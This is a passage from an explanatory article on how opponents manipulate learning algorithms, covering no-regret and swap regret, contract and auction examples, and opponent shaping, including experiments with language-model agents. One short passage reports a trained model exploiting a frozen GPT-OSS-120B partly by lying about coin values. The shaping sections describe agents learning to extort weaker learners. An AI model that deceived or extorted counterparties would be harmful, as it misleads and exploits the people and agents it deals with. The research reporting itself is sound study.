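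A very simple algorithm works against an impatient buyer. The seller starts at a price of 1, cuts it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about 1%. Suppose again that the item is worth 0.80. A buyer who gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before would start accepting once the price fell to about 0.73. A perfectly patient buyer would refuse about 480 times and pay less than 0.01 in each of the remaining 9,500 rounds.

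Amin and colleagues use a second algorithm for buyers whose valuation varies. It alternates between testing every price and charging the one that did best. A buyer that lies loses more when the test periods are longer, because it has to turn down more purchases that it wants.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient. An advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release, and people who have just looked at a product soon lose interest. Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that bidders in search-advertising auctions behaved strategically and lowered the seller's revenue. A trader who can trade with the same market maker every day for months has more reason to be patient.

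### What the optimizer has to know

To plan when to switch from Top to Bottom, the optimizer must know the learner's payoffs, which determine when Mid will catch up. It doesn't need to watch the learner or know its exact rule. Real counterparties often don't know the learner's payoffs.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, asked whether an optimizer could discover the learner's payoffs during play and reach the Stackelberg value, a modest target. They found that this is impossible in general, even if the optimizer knows that the payoffs are one of just two possibilities. For any method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner conceals which possibility is true and, in one of the two cases, keeps the optimizer below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

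The optimizer can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues work out two cases:

- A learner with two actions always shifts towards the one that would have paid more in the last round. The direction of each shift then reveals which action it prefers, and the optimizer can search for the mix of its own actions at which the learner's preference changes.
- A learner follows a known formula with known step sizes. The size of each shift then reveals the payoffs themselves, apart from noise, which the optimizer can average out by repeating each of its actions many times.

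Once it has good estimates, the optimizer commits to a strategy close to the best one, but shifted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the response the optimizer wants. In Deng and colleagues' game, an equal mix of Top and Bottom leaves the learner indifferent between Right and Mid, and the optimizer would lose 2 per round if the learner chose Mid. If the optimizer plays Bottom only 49% of the time, the learner strictly prefers Right, and the optimizer gives up only 0.04 per round.

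Both methods assume that the optimizer sees the learner's probabilities, not just its moves. Market makers publish their quotes, but a counterparty would need many observations to estimate how likely the market maker's program was to choose each quote. Keeping the details of a learning rule secret should therefore give some protection. Secrecy would not have stopped the free-item auction, which works against every mean-based rule.

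### How hard it is to plan

Even an optimizer who knows everything has to find a good plan, but this is easy in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that the optimizer can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff is then below that of the best possible plan by at most the learner's regret.

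In other games, a good move for the optimizer now may spoil a better one later. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's totals as a position that the optimizer steers between regions, each corresponding to one of the learner's actions. They left open how to find the best route.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan against multiplicative weights whose payoff is within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan's. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most researchers doubt. They constructed games in which finding such a plan would also solve a version of the travelling-salesman problem.

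Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that can randomise. In their games, the optimizer has to spend rounds preparing an option before profiting from it, and preparing one option can make others useless. To do well, the optimizer has to find a large set of options that don't interfere with each other, which is another classic hard problem.

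These results give a learner little practical protection. They concern the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game, and they do not rule out finding a profitable plan that is far from the best. The two traders in Oslo did not need an optimal plan, and the plan for Deng and colleagues' game has two steps. Researchers have also found efficient methods for several special cases, including auctions, contracts and games in which each player has two actions.

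### Whether noise protects the learner

Real learners often work from imperfect records, which might make them harder to steer. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, studied this in zero-sum games, using penalty kicks as an example. A goalkeeper is more likely to dive to the side that would have saved more shots so far. The kicker shoots left, which makes the goalkeeper more likely to dive left, and then shoots right. If the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and starts with an even record, he dives left for the second shot with probability 0.55. The kicker gains 0.10 on average from that shot, counting a goal as 1 and a save as −1. The record is then even again, so the kicker can repeat the two shots.

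If random errors that the kicker never sees distort the goalkeeper's record, the goalkeeper will sometimes favor the wrong side, but a shot to the left still makes him more likely to dive left next time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating play remains profitable as long as the learner keeps responding to new results and the noise does not change too abruptly between rounds. If the errors accumulate faster than the learning rate falls, the goalkeeper can become almost certain of one side. A single shot then barely changes his odds of diving either way, which reduces the kicker's gain but does not eliminate it.

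The paper also describes a second method, which exploits where the noisy learner tends to settle instead of how it moves. It works only if the optimizer knows the learner's average response under the noise and some strategy can beat that response. Repeating a fixed strategy gains much less. Under the paper's conditions, its total gain stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

With a standard learning rate, which falls inversely with the square root of the number of rounds played, the optimizer's total gain can grow with the square root of the game's length, with or without noise. A game 100 times as long then yields about ten times the total gain, or a tenth as much per round. In zero-sum games, the no-regret guarantee is therefore the learner's main protection, and noise adds little.

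## Learning rules that cannot be manipulated

An optimizer can profit by steering a no-regret learner, as in the game where it earned 990 by switching from Top to Bottom. When one learner faces one optimizer, a stronger guarantee called no-swap-regret prevents this. It makes the learning rule non-manipulable, meaning that an opponent gains nothing by varying its strategy over time.

### Swap regret

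Suppose a learner and an optimizer play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and tie every time.

| Rounds | Both play | Learner earns | Always rock would earn | Always paper would earn | Always scissors would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rock | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 100 | Paper | 0 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | Scissors | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single move would have earned more than 0, so the learner has no regret. But every time it played rock, paper would have won. If it had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, it would have earned 300. Swap regret counts this missed gain:

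swap regret = (total payoff with the best replacements) − (learner's total payoff)

A learner's swap regret is how much more it could have earned, against the same moves by its opponent, by choosing one substitute for each action and playing it every time it played that action. The substitute may be the action itself. A learning rule is no-swap-regret if its swap regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

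The missed gain matters if the optimizer has a reason to want ties. If it earns 1 for each tie and nothing otherwise, it earned 300 here. Its best fixed strategy is to play rock slightly less than two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise. The learner's best response is rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors. Over 300 rounds, the optimizer would earn about 200 and the learner about 100. The Stackelberg value is therefore two thirds of a point per round, and the 300 ties gave the optimizer a third of a point more per round, at the learner's expense.

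*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action. In rock-paper-scissors, the copy for rock learns what to play instead of rock, giving more weight to rounds in which the learner was more likely to play rock. Each round, the learner chooses probabilities for its moves that would stay the same if it drew a move and then let that move's copy choose the replacement. Because each copy is a no-regret rule, playing some other fixed move every time the learner played rock would have gained it little, and the same is true for paper and scissors.

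### Why varying the strategy stops paying

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer facing a no-swap-regret learner earns at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. They proved this by grouping the rounds according to what the learner played.

In the rounds where the learner played rock, the optimizer played some mix of rock, paper and scissors. If paper would have done better against that mix, the learner would have gained by replacing rock with paper in those rounds. A no-swap-regret learner can make such a mistake in only a vanishing share of rounds. Otherwise, rock was a best response to the mix, so the optimizer earned what it would have earned by committing to that mix, which is by definition at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played paper or scissors, and so to the whole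 game.

This also explains why a learner with two actions is safe with any no-regret rule. It can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. Ordinary regret measures the gain from each of the first two changes. The gain from an exchange is the sum of those two gains, so it can't be large if neither of them is.

In constant-sum games, the learner can have swap regret and still be safe. If the optimizer in the table had been rewarded for wins instead of ties, the learner's swap regret would still have been 300, but the optimizer would have earned nothing.

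The guarantee is also necessary in a sense. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025), no-swap-regret rules are exactly the learning rules that hold every optimizer to the Stackelberg value in ordinary two-player games. A program that always plays rock is also non-manipulable, since it never reacts, but an opponent can beat it every round by playing paper.

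Having no swap regret does not protect a learner from an opponent who commits to a fixed strategy, such as the buyer who refused every price above 0.10.

### The menu of a learning rule

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by the outcomes an optimizer can bring about. It describes a long game by the share of rounds in which each combination of moves occurred, which takes nine numbers for rock-paper-scissors. These numbers leave out the order of play, but they are enough to calculate both players' average payoffs and the learner's regret and swap regret.

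The menu of a learning rule is the set of all long-run outcomes that some optimizer could bring about, including averages of those outcomes. A learner that adopts a rule in effect offers this menu to the optimizer, which picks the outcome it likes best.

Some outcomes are on the menu of every no-regret rule. If the optimizer keeps playing the same mix, the learner ends up best-responding to it, so every mix paired with its best response must be available. A no-swap-regret rule offers only these outcomes and averages of them, as the sorting argument shows. All no-swap-regret rules therefore share one menu, however differently they work, and it is the smallest that any no-regret rule can have. (The result excludes some unusual games, such as those in which the learner has two identical actions.)

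The all-ties outcome is not on this menu, but some no-regret rules do offer it.

### Rules that another rule can beat

One learning rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimizer and more against at least one. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

A rock-paper-scissors rule that offers the all-ties outcome earns 0 against the optimizer who likes ties, while a no-swap-regret rule earns 1/3 per round. Removing the all-ties outcome from the menu doesn't reduce what the learner earns against any other optimizer, because an optimizer that would have chosen it has to pick another, and every outcome on a no-regret menu gives the learner at least 0 in this game.

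Arunachaleswaran and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. A no-regret rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when all the outcomes on its menu that are worst for the learner are also on the no-swap-regret menu. No-swap-regret rules always meet this condition. They prove that the test is correct for menus with finitely many corners and conjecture that it is correct for the rest.

Many common rules fail the test in some games. Follow-the-regularized-leader is a family of rules, including multiplicative weights, that choose the mix of actions with the highest total past payoff after subtracting a penalty for relying too heavily on one action. The researchers found a game in which another rule dominates every member of this family. The game's payoffs come from *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024), which studies an employer, or principal, that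 pays a worker a share of the revenue from each round's work.

In their example, with the amounts multiplied by twelve, the worker has three choices. No effort costs the worker nothing and brings in nothing, moderate effort costs 2 and brings in 6 on average, and full effort costs 6 and brings in 12. If the principal pays the worker a fixed share of what comes in, the best shares for the principal are one third, which leads to moderate effort, and two thirds, which leads to full effort. Either leaves the principal 4 per round, or 4,800 over 1,200 rounds.

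Suppose the principal pays slightly more than two thirds for 600 rounds and then nothing. A worker who follows past totals works at full effort for the first half, earning about 1,200. When the pay stops, the total for full effort falls by 6 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 2. The worker switches to moderate effort and continues unpaid until the end, because its total reaches zero only in the last round. The principal earns 6,000, and the worker ends with nothing.

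The worker has no ordinary regret, since making no effort throughout would also have earned nothing. But replacing moderate effort with no effort would have saved 1,200. A no-swap-regret worker would have stopped making moderate effort soon after the pay stopped.

### When a manipulable rule helps both sides

Guruganesh and colleagues also raise an objection to choosing no-swap-regret rules. In some contracts, both the principal and the worker earn more if the worker uses a rule that the principal can manipulate.

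For example, suppose low effort costs the worker 1 and brings in 12, medium effort costs 5 and brings in 20, and high effort costs 20 and brings in 40. The worker can also do nothing. In each case below, the principal pays a tiny amount more than the stated share so that the worker prefers the higher effort.

| Principal's payment over 1,200 rounds | Worker's effort | Principal earns | Worker earns |
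|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of revenue | Low | 13,200 | 0 |
| Half of revenue | Medium | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Three quarters of revenue | High | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Three quarters for 800 rounds, then nothing | High, then medium | 16,000 | 6,000 |

Against a no-swap-regret worker, the principal can do no better than offer a fixed share, so it pays one twelfth and the worker earns almost nothing. If the worker follows past totals, the principal prefers the last plan. It pays generously at first because it expects unpaid work later, when the worker loses only 2,000 of the 8,000 already earned. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases still occur when the payoffs change slightly. With enough levels of effort, both sides' earnings can grow by any factor.

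The worker can get this benefit without using a rule that is open to every other kind of manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest starting with the no-swap-regret menu and adding outcomes that help the learner. Each added outcome must leave the learner with no ordinary regret and with more than the minimum it could guarantee itself. The outcome in the last row of the table qualifies because the worker earns 6,000, which equals what its best single effort level would have earned and exceeds the guaranteed minimum of 0.

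The worker offers that outcome by following an agreed schedule as long as the principal does, and switching to a no-swap-regret rule if the principal departs from it. The schedule can alternate two paid rounds of high effort with one unpaid round of medium effort, so the worker never has to trust the principal for long.

The worker cannot tell which outcomes are worth adding unless it knows something about what the principal wants. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume that the learner has a list of possible opponents and a probability for each. They show how to efficiently compute the best no-regret rule for that list. Under this rule, the learner offers each type of opponent an outcome that the opponent will choose, with a no-swap-regret rule as the fallback.

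So the objection does show that protection from manipulation isn't always worth what the learner gives up for it. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, and which is best depends on the opponent. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues still conclude in *Menus*, a survey of this work, that no-swap-regret is the best commitment for a learner meant to be robust. That seems right for a learner that knows little about its opponents, such as a market maker, which usually can't identify its customers, let alone agree on a schedule with them.

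In contracts, uncertainty about when the job ends may also give a worker some protection, because the principal needs to know how many rounds remain to decide when to stop paying. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the principal's guaranteed advantage over offering the best fixed share shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. This uncertainty would also remove the principal's reason to be generous at the start.

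### Several learners and one optimizer

Market makers compete with each other, and a large trader may deal with several at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a group can be manipulated even when each market maker follows its own no-swap-regret rule.

In their example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 when the learners' choices differ. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret rule and see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of choosing 1. They draw their choices independently, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

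The optimizer can keep p there by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. This keeps the counts of 0s and 1s nearly equal, so the learners differ in almost exactly half of the rounds. If the optimizer tosses a fair coin instead, chance makes one number come up more often, and both learners lean towards it. With the learning rate used in the proof, they differ in roughly 48.5% of rounds. Any other fixed mix also earns less than alternating, and the gap does not disappear in longer games.

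Neither learner has made a mistake it could correct alone. The optimizer gains from the relation between the two learners' choices, which neither learner's swap regret measures. If the learners shared a private source of randomness, they could act as a single learner and the two-player result would apply. But competitors may not trust each other enough to share one, and regulators often restrict what competitors can tell each other.

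#### A joint rule and its cost

Collina and colleagues also construct rules that make the group non-manipulable while giving each learner no-swap-regret. The target is a set of outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed mix and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response, along with averages of such outcomes. In each round, the learners do the following:

1. They calculate how far the record of play has drifted from the target.
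2. They set up an imaginary game in which they keep their own payoffs and an imaginary opponent earns more by increasing that drift.
3. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game and play their parts of it.

The drift shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the real optimizer does. The learners don't need to know the optimizer's payoffs, but they must know each other's and all follow the same procedure. In an extended version, a learner that detects another departing harmfully from the procedure switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret rule. It keeps its own guarantee, but the group may lose its joint protection.

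The main obstacle is computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, which most researchers believe cannot be done efficiently for games in general. Collina and colleagues prove that better-designed learning rules cannot avoid this problem. They take any two-player game and add an optimizer that can bet, in each round, that one of the players would gain by switching to a particular action. The bet pays exactly that gain. If a pair of learning rules keeps the optimizer's average winnings close to zero, the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium in many rounds. Efficient learning rules that worked in every game would therefore also find equilibria efficiently.

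The result does not rule out efficient rules for particular kinds of games, and researchers have found some for single-item auctions. It is still an open question whether competing market makers could use similar rules.

### Assumptions that real agents break

The guarantees for a single learner apply most directly to a small game that two players repeat many times. The setting of a trading program differs from this in several ways.

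**Few actions.** A market maker's policy sets a quote for every combination of inventory, recent orders and client type, so the number of possible policies is enormous. It is also unclear what replacing one policy with another means. Suppose a dealer quotes each of two client groups a wide spread half the time and a narrow spread the other half. The dealer could be alternating between wide for both and narrow for both, or quoting wide to one group and narrow to the other and regularly swapping the two. Replacing "wide for both" with another policy changes the dealer's behaviour only in the first case.

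Researchers have therefore proposed several versions of swap regret for larger games. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced profile swap regret, which is low exactly when the learner is non-manipulable. They give an efficient rule that keeps it low, but calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. An outside auditor could therefore have trouble measuring how vulnerable a learner has been. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) presents a simpler rule with the same protection. The rule's guaranteed limit on a related measure, linear swap regret, grows with the number of dimensions needed to describe the learner's choices. With twice as many dimensions, the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same average guarantee.

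In the standard model, the learner sees what every action would have earned in each round, but a market maker sees only which orders its own quotes attracted. Versions of these rules exist for learners with such limited information, but those learners have to experiment in some rounds. Hartline points out that in the classical model, an action affects only the current round's payoff. A market maker's purchase changes its inventory and therefore its later profits, so one round's result doesn't show what a different quote would have been worth.

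**Long games.** Suppose a dealer uses multiplicative weights to choose among 139 prices, as many as Colliard and colleagues' dealers had. If profits are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound Hartline gives guarantees an average regret below 0.01 only after almost 200,000 rounds. This bound covers ordinary regret and assumes the dealer learns after each round what every price would have earned. The market may change long before that many rounds have passed, and an optimizer can profit in the meantime.

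No result about regret protects a learner whose opponent controls the recorded payoffs, because the learner calculates swap regret from those records. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose an opponent could make the record show a win every time the learner played paper. The learner would keep playing paper and have no swap regret according to its records, while the opponent could play scissors and win every round.

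## Opponents that steer another agent's learning

The optimizers in the last two sections use some knowledge of the learner's rule or payoffs to plan their actions. An agent can also discover by trial and error how to steer another agent's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing actions or changes to one's own policy for their effect on how the other agent will learn. The shaper is usually a learner itself, so the other agent may be steering it at the same time.

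Most experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more in any round, whatever the other player does, so a no-regret learner that judges its moves round by round ends up defecting almost always. No opponent can then push it below 1 point per round, but two such learners get about 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

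### Extortion by a fixed strategy

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) identifies strategies that let one player take most of the gains from cooperation. In one example, the extortioner cooperates with a fixed probability for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Last round | Extortioner's points | Other player's points | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
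|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a long game, these probabilities make the extortioner's gain over 1 point per round three times the other player's gain. To see why, count the extortioner's cooperation as 1 in a round when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. After both cooperate, its expected cooperation falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. The changes in the other three rows are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. In every row, the change equals

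1/26 × [(extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (other player's points − 1)]

Cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so its changes average zero over a long game. The expression in square brackets must therefore also average zero, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the other player is a learner that starts by always defecting and adjusts how often it cooperates in whichever direction pays more.

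| Learner cooperates in | Learner earns per round | Extortioner earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% of rounds | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 100% of rounds | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Every increase in cooperation raises the learner's payoff, so it ends up cooperating all the time. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher strategy, with a factor of five instead of three, against a learner that improved its score in small steps. In every run, the learner ended up always cooperating, and the extortioner earned 3.94 while the learner earned 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

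The extortioner never changes its strategy, so it earns no more than the Stackelberg value, and the learner does better than it would by defecting. The result is unfair because of the factor of three. With a factor of one, the same formula can produce tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and shares the gains equally.

A player that recognises extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides. Press and Dyson point out that this helps only if the extortioner notices and might lower its demand. Two extortioners that meet each end up with 1 point per round, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* cites work showing that extortion does not take over evolving populations. But extortion can work on people. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the computer extortioners ended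 up averaging more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule, LOLA, that takes the opponent's next update into account. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats the opponent's policy as fixed and moves its own policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. LOLA adds a second term:

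change in own policy = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, δ is the agent's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for its opponent. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second term multiplies what the agent would gain from a shift in the opponent's policy by the effect of the agent's policy on the opponent's next learning step.

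In a simplified game, the second term can reverse the first. The opponent moves first and cooperates with probability y. If the opponent cooperates, the agent cooperates with probability r. If the opponent defects, the agent always defects. With the payoffs above, V₁ = 1 + y(4 − 2r) and V₂ = 1 + y(3r − 1). Suppose y and r are both 0.5, and η is 0.2.

- The first term, leaving out δ, is −2y = −1. Reciprocating less often would pay more against the opponent's current policy.
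- The second term is 0.2 × (4 − 2r) × 3 = 1.8. Reciprocating more often would teach the opponent to cooperate, which would benefit the agent.

The sum is +0.8, so a LOLA agent reciprocates more. A naive learner reciprocates less, and once r falls below one third, the opponent learns to defect. An agent that only predicted the opponent's next step would not prevent this, because −2y is negative for any y it might predict.

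In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, while pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect. LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs and policy, or an estimate of the policy from past moves. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner.

### Treating the whole learning run as one game

LOLA considers only the opponent's next learning step. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the opponent's entire learning run as one long game. In its method, M-FOS, each turn of the long game is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shaper sees both players' latest policies and chooses its next policy, while the opponent makes an ordinary learning update. After 100 turns, the run starts again with a fresh opponent. Over many runs, the shaper learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff,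 without a formula for how the opponent learns.

In Lu and colleagues' game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
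| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA scored higher than the naive learner it steered, but that learner also scored higher than it would have against another naive learner. M-FOS left its opponent worse off. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner updated its policy in small steps and lagged behind each switch, so it averaged less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting.

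The shaper's own score is less remarkable. M-FOS averaged −0.51, and the Stackelberg value is at most −0.50 because an opponent that can secure −2 will never accept less from a fixed strategy. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a faster-adapting one, which saw the shaper's next policy and played a best response to it, M-FOS earned less, −0.71, but still settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

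The victory over LOLA depended on how the researchers trained the shaper. They used two training methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, −1.03 and −1.02.

### Language models and learned update rules

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Two copies of the model played 20-round games. The naive copy updated after every game, while the shaper updated after every five games and had a running count of earlier outcomes in its prompt. The table gives average payoffs per round after training, over five runs with a shaper.

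| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. No fixed strategy could earn more than 3.67 against a best-responding opponent, so the shaper exceeded the Stackelberg value, at least by the end, though the scores leave out what it gave up during training. Its opponent almost always cooperated and earned a tenth of what defecting would have guaranteed. The opponent had probably come to try defection too rarely to discover that it scored higher, much like the dealer programs that kept their old prices after costs fell.

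In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt hares alone. Naive learners usually hunted hares, but the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it, which was better for both. The shaper had nothing to gain in this game by exploiting its opponent.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also report a nearly perfect score for the shaper in matching pennies, a zero-sum game. This is weaker evidence of steering because they had cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, and a player can beat a nearly stationary opponent without changing what that opponent learns.

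Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested more directly whether steering was responsible. They trained one neural network to update another network's policy after each match. The first network received only its own payoffs and the moves in its own matches. Its training rewarded the total payoff over a series of matches, with no separate reward for shaping.

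Over 50 matches against this agent, a naive learner's cooperation rose from about half of all rounds to 92.9%, while the agent ended up cooperating in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed each series with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have come from changes in the agent's policy. In the Coin Game, a larger, grid-based game, the same approach produced little more than an ordinary learning rule. The researchers attribute this to the limited kinds of update they allowed in that game.

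### Extortion or cooperation

Shaping can make a learner more cooperative while producing a very unequal result. Researchers often present it as a way to get selfish agents to cooperate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for example, describes M-FOS as guiding a naive learner in the Coin Game "toward socially optimal cooperation". In this game, a player earns one point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. When M-FOS played a naive learner, Lu and colleagues reported scores of 44.26 for M-FOS and −24.62 for the learner. Two naive learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. The learner left more of the shaper's coins alone, but it scored far lower than naive learners did against each other, and the pair's combined score was less than half that of two shapers.

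Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that extortion is itself the route to cooperation. They trained agents that read the history of the current game and adapt to it, as language models do with their context. The researchers tested the argument in steps:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each within a single game.
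2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort it.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

Freezing the first agent's weights did not protect it, because it still adapted within each game. In the third step, Weis and colleagues' agents both make demands and respond to pressure, so each one's demands push the other towards cooperation. By contrast, two of Press and Dyson's extortioners playing each other earn only 1 point each, because their strategies never change.

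Whether agents learned to cooperate depended on their training partners. They cooperated when they spent half of their games with other learners and half with random fixed strategies. Without the fixed strategies, or when the researchers told them whom they were facing, they ended up defecting. Lee and colleagues' tournament also suggests that training partners matter. Their agent, which trained partly against itself, cooperated with its own copies in 93.4% of rounds. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners did badly with their own copies, while a version that gradually moved on to training with other shapers cooperated almost fully.

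A shaper can also learn to reciprocate without making heavy demands. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with Advantage Alignment. This method reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has done badly. In their main game, two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. The players do best over time by giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

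| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary model and an unconditional cooperator | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment model and an ordinary model | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues then froze an Advantage Alignment model and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it. The new model learned to cooperate. When they did the same with a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, the new model learned to exploit it, partly by lying about whose coins were worth more. But the method is not reliable, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy models.

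#### When neither side gives way

Mutual shaping can also end very badly. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, a player who drives straight gains 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, because each drove straight to teach the other to swerve and neither expected the other to do the same. *COLA* (2022), which tries to remove this inconsistency, calls such behaviour "arrogant". M-FOS and a simpler successor, SHAPER, had the same problem in Lee and colleagues' tournament. Both drove straight, and they mostly crashed against Lee and colleagues' own agent because it did not yield.

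Shaping therefore seems to let an agent extort a learner that cannot shape it in return. When both agents can shape each other, they often learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each can reward the other's concessions, but not in chicken, where each needs the other to give way. Even successful cooperation benefits only the players, so competing dealers that learned to reciprocate could keep their prices high at their clients' expense.

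## Adversarial training of market makers

A developer can train an opponent to expose an agent's weaknesses before real counterparties find them. In this method, called adversarial training, the agent and the opponent learn together, and the opponent is rewarded for the agent's losses.

### Origins in robotics

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues developed the method for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in reality because the simulator has the friction or the robot's weight slightly wrong. Developers can vary such properties during training, but they can't list everything that might differ. Pinto and colleagues instead treated any difference as an extra force on the robot and let an adversary choose that force.

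In one task, a one-legged robot learns to hop forward while the adversary pushes its foot. They train in alternation, each against a fixed version of the other. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns the pushes that the robot handles worst. If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to handle only that adversary's pushes.

Robots trained this way coped better with unfamiliar weights and levels of friction, and lost little or no performance in ordinary conditions. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 with normal training, and the best hopper scored 3,590, against 3,614. But Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and that a robot learns nothing from an adversary that can always knock it over.

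### A game between a market maker and the market

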